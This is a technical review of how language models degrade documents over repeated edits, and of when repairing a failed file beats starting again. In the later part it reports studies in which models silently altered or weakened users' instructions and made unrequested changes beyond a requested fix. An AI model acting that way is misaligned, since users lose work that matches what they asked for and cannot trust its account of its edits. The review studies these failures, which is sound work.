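In the main test, GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% after ten round trips, losing 20.6 points in the first five and 7.9 in the next five. It kept 94.3% after the first round trip. If each later one had removed the same share of what remained, 56% would have been left after ten (0.943 to the power of 10), so the first loss did not predict the rest.

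One reason is that the losses were very uneven. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures account for about 80% of GPT-5.4's total loss and a larger share for the other models in the table.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one by the tenth | Share of all loss |
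|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Few of GPT-5.4's documents therefore scored near its 71.5% average. In 45% of its runs, no round trip lowered the score by ten points or more. Runs with these critical failures lost about 48 points to them on average, while smaller drops accounted for only about 6 points per run. The better models made fewer of these large errors and made them later.

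Averaging over documents of unequal difficulty makes losses appear to slow down. Suppose half the documents lose nothing in any edit and the rest keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is the same 94.3%, but after ten it is 65%. If only a quarter of documents are at risk and keep 77.2% each time, the average after ten is 77%. GPT-5.4's result lies between 65% and 77%. Its critical failures also fit this explanation. If the 13.9% risk in the first round trip had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth. Among runs with no critical failure in the first nine round trips, the risk in the tenth was only about 4%.

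Repeating the same edits also slowed the losses. Each document had between five and ten edits, so those with fewer than ten repeated at least one by the tenth round trip. In a separate test, the researchers repeated one edit and its inverse ten times. GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied. After one round trip, the two scores had been within one percentage point of each other. A model that has already dropped a field can't drop it again, and content that survives one sorting will probably survive the next. New kinds of edit caused most of the losses because each created new opportunities for error.

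Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly corrupted it. The researchers separated the two by comparing the number of elements before and after editing. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and scores 0.70, they attribute 0.10 of the loss to deletion and 0.20 to corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting entries after each edit would therefore catch much of a weak model's damage but miss most of a strong model's.

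### Objections to the test

The benchmark assumes that a user hands over a document and hardly looks at it between edits. Microsoft later described it as a stress test and a diagnostic tool, not a measure of task success or user outcomes. Microsoft's objection is fair, since a person who opened the ledger after each edit would notice if half of it were missing. Large failures are the easiest to notice and cause most of the loss, so even a crude check could help a lot. Some of the recorded failures were syntax errors, which an ordinary parser would have caught. But a changed amount in an otherwise tidy ledger is hard to spot. The benchmark's own parsers couldn't have found it during real work either, because they compare the file with the original, and a real edit is supposed to change the file.

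There is little direct evidence on how much checks reduce such losses over a series of edits. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash had to keep the files of four related projects consistent as their sources changed. Some runs relied on self-review, and others received a checker's reports, with or without a list of unresolved items. Carrying the list forward changed when the models made their repairs, even where the final result was equally good. The experiment involved only two source changes, so it can't show what checking would do over ten or twenty.

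Microsoft also points out that the tools were basic, and a product built for a particular kind of work might supply the missing checks. But access to Python alone did not solve the problem.

The inverse edits are a more basic weakness, because users seldom ask for a change and then for its exact reversal. When a round trip fails, the score doesn't distinguish a bad edit from a bad reversal. Models may be much worse at undoing edits than at making them, in which case the scores would understate how well they do in ordinary work. The scores can also be too high, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it labeled 16.7% of them as carrying out only part of the instruction.

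The edits were also demanding, because the researchers required each one to transform existing content rather than only add text. Someone who asks a model to insert one paragraph would probably see less damage. But the researchers expect even higher losses when someone asks for 20 different changes, with no edit repeated.

### Preservation in office files

A benchmark can avoid inverse edits if its makers specify by hand what each edit should and should not change. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) does this for OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the correct figure is 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in a related presentation and the conclusions drawn from the number, without changing the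 raw records or any other state or month.

The September 2026 results cover the products WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, which runs gpt-6-sol according to the records. An output passes only if it meets every requirement.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy: one small change in one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: changes with consequences elsewhere | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
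| Hard: linked changes in three files | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The hard tasks used very large files, including spreadsheets of at least 160,000 rows and presentations of more than 100 slides. The agents returned valid files in 145 of 150 cases, but none passed. Damage to protected content was only part of the reason, because no output made all the required changes. Average scores were 35 to 44 out of 100 for required changes and 73 to 83 for preservation. The preservation scores are less reassuring than they seem, because an agent that returned its files untouched would score 100.

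Unwanted damage is easier to judge in outputs that made every required change. On the medium tasks, WorkBuddy produced 45 of these and Codex 49. Eight of WorkBuddy's (18%) and five of Codex's (10%) still failed. On the easy tasks, Codex made every required change, and all eight of its failures occurred because a previously hidden worksheet was visible in the returned file. This unrequested change is a minor one.

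Three other failures could do more harm, and a reader who checked only the requested change would have missed them. In one workbook, WorkBuddy reportedly replaced an averaging formula with its result. The value was correct at the time but would no longer update when the source data changed. In a contract, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first submit a compliant invoice. In a flight report, it updated the definition of a delay to 15 minutes or more but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late marked as on time.

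The automatic checks also rejected some good work. One failed Codex's exact figure of 20.075477 million megawatt-hours because the reference was rounded to 20.0755 million. Another rejected a note that gave the right information because it didn't use a particular Chinese phrase. No independent reviewers have gone through the outputs. Some agents had more attempts than others, and the 50 hard tasks reuse only four sets of source material. The pass rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking the products.

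OfficeEditBench addresses two of the objections to DELEGATE-52, because its agents are full products and its edits go in one direction. But each task is a single request, so it can't show whether damage builds up. If each of ten requests carried the 10% risk seen in Codex's otherwise correct outputs, only about a third of files would come through all ten undamaged. Losses slowed in DELEGATE-52, which suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic. *DocOps* (2026), which also tests edits to documents in their native formats, comes closer to testing a sequence, and reports that agents do substantially worse when a task requires them to keep track of changes over many steps.

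### From new edits to repairs

DELEGATE-52 uses a new transformation each time, while a repair pass corrects a file that should otherwise stay the same. A typical repair is also more local, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on edits that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on those that changed individual pieces of text. A repair loop is therefore likely to lose less content per pass, and it is also much shorter. After four interactions, GPT-5.4 had lost 10.7% of the content when the edits varied and 7.9% when one edit was repeated. A few narrow corrections would probably lose less than either figure.

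File length, however, may increase the damage. The largest documents in the experiment had 10,000 tokens, a third of the length of the 30,000-token file in the earlier repair-loop example. If the loss of 0.7% per 1,000 tokens continued up to 30,000 tokens, a single round trip would destroy more than a fifth of the file. This estimate extrapolates far from an uneven trend in one model, and nobody has tested it. Still, fitting in the context window is no reason to assume that a long file survives rewriting as well as a short one.

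Models also tend to change more than a repair requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this on faulty programs whose smallest possible fix was known. Many strong models repaired the program but also added checks or restructured code that already worked. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting solved 82.3% of the tasks, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, which combined a high success rate with small edits. Good repairs therefore do not require over-editing. The extra changes may be harmless in a program with thorough tests, but in a ledger or a contract, each one could corrupt something that no validator checks.

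A loop that sends only the latest version can still cause this kind of damage. In DELEGATE-52, the inputs were short and the models saw no earlier attempts, but errors still accumulated because each edit started from the faulty result of the last. The degradation view is therefore right that repetition can do harm without a long history. Self-conditioning on a record of failures can't be the main cause here, although a damaged document may itself encourage further errors. Software can limit the harm by controlling which changes reach the file, as *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does for small edits to LaTeX documents.

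The newest model in the DELEGATE-52 study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Scores had been rising fast, so models from late 2026 may preserve far more, but the later evidence comes from different tests. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), for example, tested first drafts rather than repeated rewriting, but it gives some reason for caution about unrequested changes. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently altered or weakened the user's instructions in 42.8% of 145 business requests, compared with 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

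## Whether to keep repairing or start again

When a file is still wrong after a repair pass, the developer can ask for another repair or discard the file and send the original request again. A repair keeps the parts that already work, but it also shows the model its own mistakes. The choice depends on how often each method succeeds and how much it costs to run.

### What equal cost means

Researchers compare repairing with starting again by allowing each method the same number of attempts, model calls or tokens, and this choice can determine which method performs better. To make a repair, the model has to read the faulty version and its errors as well as the original request. A repair uses more tokens than a fresh attempt if the model rewrites the whole file, and far fewer if it returns only the lines it changed.

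OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to the earlier repair-loop example, with 40,000 tokens of source material and a 30,000-token file. It assumes the file is the 1,000-entry ledger, which a fresh attempt gets entirely right 37% of the time. The last column gives the success rate each method needs to match fresh attempts in correct files per dollar.

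| Next step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Break-even success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh attempt | 40,000 | 30,000 | $1.90 | 37% |
| Repair, whole file rewritten | 71,000 | 30,000 | $2.21 | 43% |
| Repair, only changed lines returned | 71,000 | 1,000 | $0.76 | 15% |

The calculation leaves out the discount for cached input and the reasoning tokens, which could easily cost more than the edit itself. Even so, a repair that returns only a few lines of a long file can fail quite often and still cost less than starting again. Nearly all the published comparisons use short programs, where a fresh attempt is cheap.

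### Repair trees

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues worked out the basic method for comparing repair with starting again. For each task, the model wrote several first programs. Each failing program was paired with one or more explanations of its fault, and each explanation led to a repaired program. The researchers called the result a repair tree and compared its success with that of an equal number of independent first attempts, counting every program in the tree.

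On APPS, a set of programming problems of mixed difficulty, GPT-4 did best with many first programs and few repairs of each. Ten first programs with one repair each, up to 20 programs in all, had a pass rate 5% higher than 20 fresh attempts. Two first programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 3% lower than 22 fresh attempts. Having more first programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct for a repair to fix it.

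When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The researchers also ran the comparison by tokens generated, because counting programs ignores the tokens used for explanations. The overall trends stayed the same.

### Comparisons on small models

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma tested the parts of the repair prompt separately to see which one helps. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks and stopped as soon as a program passed. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the output tokens used.

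| What the retry prompt contained | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original request only | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

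Fresh attempts used the fewest output tokens at every size, and counting input tokens would widen the gap. Showing models the test results gave no measurable improvement over only telling them the program was wrong. Models that saw their failed program returned a near-copy of it in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts.

The penalty for seeing a failed program was smaller for models with better first attempts. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20.1% of the tasks at first, lost 13.8 points. Qwen 7B started at 70.9% and lost 1.9 points. If the trend continued, the penalty would disappear in a strong model, but the trend gives no reason to expect repair to work better than starting again.

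İşcan (2026) reached a different conclusion about test results in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. The study used even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 18 more cases than retries that showed only the failing code. Adding facts from the test runs to the retries closed this gap, and repair and fresh attempts then solved 26 cases each. Generic statements in the same layout helped much less, which suggests that the facts themselves mattered. But this advantage reversed in a small separate sample, so the disagreement with Verma is still open. In both studies, feedback at best brought repair roughly level with starting again.

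### Small edits on larger models

A small edit takes the least work of any repair, but it did badly in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, September 2026), which tested models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B. Software used test runs to find the most suspicious lines of a failed program, usually only one, and deleted them. The model then filled the gap using the surrounding code.

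Among 177 programs in which the tests could single out a place, 4.4% of these edits succeeded, compared with 10.1% of fresh attempts. An edit took about 22 output tokens and a fresh attempt 371, so 16 edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt, but together they solved only 6.8% of the programs. In 48.9% of the edits, the model put back the lines that the software had deleted.

This is a weaker form of repair than most developers use, because the test results were used only to choose where to edit, and the model was not told what had gone wrong. It still shows that a low price per attempt helps little when nearly all the attempts are the same.

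Jha also describes a contrary result from Luan and colleagues, who studied failures in systems of several cooperating agents and restarted each run from a point before the failure. An intervention aimed at the symptom fixed 20.15% of 536 failures, compared with 6.90% for rerunning the same steps without guidance. Those runs are much longer than a single function, and targeted repair may help more when there is more work to preserve.

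### Why sampling temperature matters

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* is the main comparison in favour of repair. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval with repair, using 112,000 tokens, and 90.9% with five fresh attempts, using 231,000. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way, using 102,000 tokens for repair and 223,000 for fresh attempts. But the repairs used a sampling temperature of 0, while the fresh attempts used 0.8.

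Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token. If the model gives token i a probability p(i), sampling at temperature T changes it to

p(i)^(1/T) / (sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the model gives one token a 60% probability and another 40%. At a temperature of 0.8 it picks the second token 38% of the time, and at 0.2 only 12%. At 0 it always picks the first.

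Fresh attempts need some randomness, because five attempts at temperature 0 would produce practically the same program five times. Repairs can need it too. In this loop, each prompt contained only the task, the last program and its error. If a repair returns the failed program unchanged, the next prompt is identical, and at temperature 0 the loop will tend to repeat itself until it reaches the limit. Repair at 0.8 might have done better by escaping such loops, or worse by spoiling careful fixes. The author, Arimbur, acknowledges that the results can't separate the value of the error reports from the effect of randomness. Verma ran every retry at 0.8 for this reason.

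The token counts are also hard to compare, because the repair loop stopped at the first program that passed, while the total for fresh attempts appears to include all five samples for every problem, even those the first sample solved. For Qwen3, that is 820 calls averaging 272 tokens each, compared with 225 calls for repair. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success and needed about 225 calls, they would have used about 61,000 tokens, well below the 102,000 that repair used.

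### Comparisons on the models of 2026

*Beyond Passing Tests* tests the most recent models, though it matches methods by the number of model calls. Its temperature settings for open models also differ between methods (0.8 for choosing the best of several attempts, 0.2 for most others). One of its benchmarks is DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in software repositories. All methods except the single run had a budget of four complete agent runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three closed models solved.

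| Model | Single run | Self-critique between runs | Reviewer's comments between runs | Best of four separate runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 80.3 |

Self-critique did worse than separate runs on all three models. Review by the same model in a separate context did better than separate runs on two of them and worse on the third. One task is worth almost a point, so most of these differences amount to a few tasks.

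Opus 5.5 scored lower when a program picked the best of four runs than it did with a single run. Making several fresh attempts requires a way to choose between them. This program ranked the runs by visible tests and analyser findings, and it may have passed over some correct ones. A repair loop has a similar weakness because it relies on the same kind of check to decide when to stop.

The review also compared 66 published techniques for improving code quality with picking the best of several attempts. Only one technique did better on its own target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about that many. But the loops in the DeepSWE comparison gave the model opinions or analyser findings, and an ordinary loop that gives it failing tests could do better.

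One such loop worked very well in *More with Less* (November 2026), a study of translating parallel scientific code between programming frameworks with up to nine repairs. In the hardest direction, from OpenMP to SYCL, none of the three models got more than 12.5% of first drafts right. After nine repairs, they got 58.3%, 75.0% and 79.2% right, and success rates were still rising as the loop used more tokens.

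The paper attributes most of the final correctness to the repair loop, but it measures the gain against the first draft. The model that reached 58.3% started at 8.3%, and ten independent attempts at that starting rate would produce at least one success 58% of the time. At a starting rate of 12.5%, the figure would be 74%. These estimates overstate the success of fresh attempts because they assume that all tasks are equally hard, so repair was probably better here. Measuring how much better, and at what cost, would require a run with fresh attempts.

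### Restarting partway

A developer can also repair for a while and then start again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a formula for when to switch. They model the effectiveness of repair as

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

where t is the number of repair attempts, E₀ is the effectiveness at the start and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts before effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is then

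t(θ) = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so the model lost half its effectiveness within two attempts and 80% within four. Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted most of them well but three poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything too quickly for any fit.

A model can produce this curve without getting any worse at repair. Suppose a loop starts with 100 failing programs. The model cannot fix half of them, and has a 60% chance of fixing each of the others on every pass. The first pass fixes 30 of the 100, the second 12 of the remaining 70 (17%), and the third about 5 of the remaining 58 (8%). These success rates give a decay rate of 0.64, the same as the fitted rate for Devstral, an open coding model.

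The restart test is better evidence because it compares two ways of using six attempts. In one, the model kept repairing its answer. In the other, the conversation was cleared at the calculated point and the model began again with only the original problem. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Repair only | Restart after 50% decay | Restart after 80% decay |
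|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Across all nine models, restarting earlier raised scores by an average of 4.0 points, and restarting later raised them by 3.5. Adnan and Kuhn write that every model improved, but Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart. Restarting did not increase token use, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used about 89,000 tokens, down from 108,000.

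The test supports restarting but provides little evidence about the formula, because it included no runs that restarted at some other point or made six fresh attempts from the beginning. The three models that gained the most from the earlier restart (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) made only one or two repairs before restarting, so much of the benefit may have come from repairing less.

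### Whether failed attempts should stay in view

Starting again removes the failed attempts from the model's input. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives one reason to expect this to help. When they planted more mistakes in the models' history, the models kept a running total less accurately, although thinking models did not show this effect.

In programming, the small-model studies by Verma and İşcan found that a single failed program in the context did harm. For stronger models, the best evidence is the 2026 comparison with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which keeping the full repair history did not raise the recovery rate and lowered results on the hardest benchmark. These findings don't rule out showing the model its last attempt, which is worth keeping in the context when it is a long file with one wrong entry. Keeping older versions is harder to justify, because each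 repeats most of the same text and contains faults that later repairs removed.

Models can also do worse when a request arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. When the researchers put the same parts into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction had done little harm. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then build on that early answer.

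A developer who has added requirements over a long exchange can collect them into one new request and start again. This advice may matter less for 2026 agents. In the FeatureLoop benchmark, recent models finished more tasks on average when the requirements came in stages than all at once. However, the benchmark differed from the 2025 experiment because each stage asked for a usable feature, whereas the simulated user in 2025 gave a single instruction in fragments.

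### When the history outgrows the window

A loop that keeps everything will eventually fill the context window, as the earlier example did at the fifth repair, and then has to rely on compaction. A summary can record that the second repair changed the rent account and why, but it can't replace a 30,000-token file or a specification whose exact wording matters. A loop should store those outside the conversation, send them in full each time, and compress only the record of what it has tried.

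That record can be short. In the example, the source material, the latest file, its errors and the new output take up 101,000 of the window's 200,000 tokens. If the loop adds a 300-token note after each repair, the remaining space holds 330 notes.

Repeated compaction loses more detail, because each new summary condenses the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five. The notes that OpenAI introduced for Codex in September 2026 are meant to avoid this. But Astra's ability to search earlier windows is risky in a repair loop, because it may retrieve test results for an old version of the file. Outdated error reports are the kind that led models to break correct programs.

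OpenAI planned to make the notes the default for Astra within weeks of launch, but its announcement gave no scores comparing them with compaction. In ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 improved its programs over five sessions with only the code carried over, which is some indirect evidence that a model can do without the earlier conversation. The benchmark didn't test carrying a summary forward, so it's unclear whether one would help.

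There is also little evidence on repairs made just before the window fills. The studies by Verma, by Adnan and Kuhn, and by Arimbur used single functions, which take up a tiny part of any current window. The loop for Synthea modules had about 50,000 tokens of background material, less than half of GPT-4o's window. ProgramBench sessions can fill a million-token window, but the benchmark does not report how well the model repaired code early and late in a session. A proper test would give a model the same faulty file and the same errors with different amounts of repair history, up to the limit, and compare each result with a fresh attempt at the same cost. These studies don't show whether the fourth repair in the example, which uses 194,000 of 200,000 tokens, is any less reliable than the first.

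### Keeping good versions and current errors

The simplest safeguard is to save the last version that passed the checks. In the guarded loop that Gao and colleagues tested, this prevented all observed damage to correct programs but also reduced the number of repairs. Across runs starting from both correct and incorrect programs, the guarded loop finished with an accepted, correct program in 211 of 270 runs, compared with 219 for the ordinary loop. The researchers had set a limit in advance that the guard must not lower the success rate by more than five percentage points. The measured drop was three points, but the margin of error reached 8.5, so the guard failed that test.

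A loop could save the good version for the user and let the model continue from the newer one, so that half-finished repairs aren't discarded. Gao and colleagues' experiment did not include such a loop.

A second safeguard is to send the model only errors from the current version of the program. Gao and colleagues replayed their recorded outputs to see what a version check would have stopped. It would have blocked every break that followed an outdated report, almost by definition. They then added a rule that the model must reply with "keep", a patch, or a request for help, so that a reply without code could no longer overwrite a working program. Together, the two rules would have cut the number of broken programs from 19 to 2 for the 7B model and from 69 to 33 for the 14B model. Many of the larger model's breaks were unrelated to outdated reports or malformed replies, so neither rule would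 have prevented them.

A model that sees only the current errors also can't notice when it is undoing an earlier fix. In the configuration-file study, security checks flipped back and forth this way. The software running the loop can watch for this by comparing each new version with all the earlier ones, which uses no tokens.

### When to stop

Loops usually make most of their gains in the first few repairs, and fresh attempts level off too. In Verma's experiment, about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two, whichever prompt the model received. But the code translation loop in *More with Less* was still improving after nine repairs, so a fixed limit of three would have lost a good deal of its success.

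A developer with logs from earlier jobs can set the limit by cost. Repair is worth continuing while its success rate on the files still failing, divided by its price, is higher than that of a fresh attempt. In the ledger example, the developer would stop once fewer than about 15% of small repairs succeed. The success rate for fresh attempts has to be measured on the same hard files, or the comparison will favour starting again. A repair that returns an unchanged file, or one identical to an earlier version, is a good reason to restart at once. These rules follow from the arithmetic and from what is known about stuck loops, but the experiments have not tested them together.

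A loop without a reliable check needs a stricter rule and should stop once the share of correct files exceeds f / (f + b), where f is the chance that a pass fixes an incorrect file and b is the chance that it breaks a correct one. Above that share, in the fix-and-break model, another pass breaks more files than it fixes on average.

### Limiting what an edit may change

Asking for edits instead of a whole new file saves money, but the evidence on quality is mixed. Small edits did worse than fresh attempts in Jha's test, and they broke more programs than full rewrites did in the study of repair without tests. Both studies used short programs, which a model can rewrite with little risk. Chen and colleagues' system, RevGuard, applies partial edits to documents and adds a check on which parts the edits may change.

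RevGuard first has a model turn the user's instruction into a contract that specifies the document version it applies to, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and the exact passages that must survive. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract allowed two changed lines in one file and protected the author's name and two section labels. Software then previews the edit, checks it against the contract, and saves exactly what it previewed. If someone else has changed the document in the meantime, the software does not save the edit.

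In the largest test, three small commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, edited LaTeX documents while the researchers introduced faults, such as removing a protected passage.

| How the edit reached the document | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole file replaced | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
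| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the standard tool for combining changes to code, completed all 36 tasks in which the only difficulty was that the document had changed during the edit. It cannot detect which changes the user wanted, so it saved most of the other faults.

The table makes the contracts look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers chose faults that a contract can detect, and nearly all the failures of the patches and of Git happened because one of those faults got through. With fewer faults, the plain patches would have done much better. The second model's review didn't raise the number of completed tasks. The researchers also set out to show that the reviewed version would always produce a valid contract, but it failed once in 180 cases, so they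 call the formal result inconclusive.

A contract also can't verify that an edit is correct. In a later test, a model was supposed to change a heading but instead changed the same phrase in a comment. RevGuard accepted the edit because it stayed within its two lines and left every protected passage intact.

A repair loop could use the same idea by deriving the contract from the error report. If the validator rejects entry 412 of a 1,000-entry ledger, the contract would let the model change only that entry. This would prevent most of the unnoticed damage that rewriting does to long files. It would also block a correct repair whenever the error is actually elsewhere, such as in the account that entry 412 refers to, so the loop would need a way to request a wider contract. Chen and colleagues tested single small edits, so it is not yet known how often a series of repairs would run into this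 problem.
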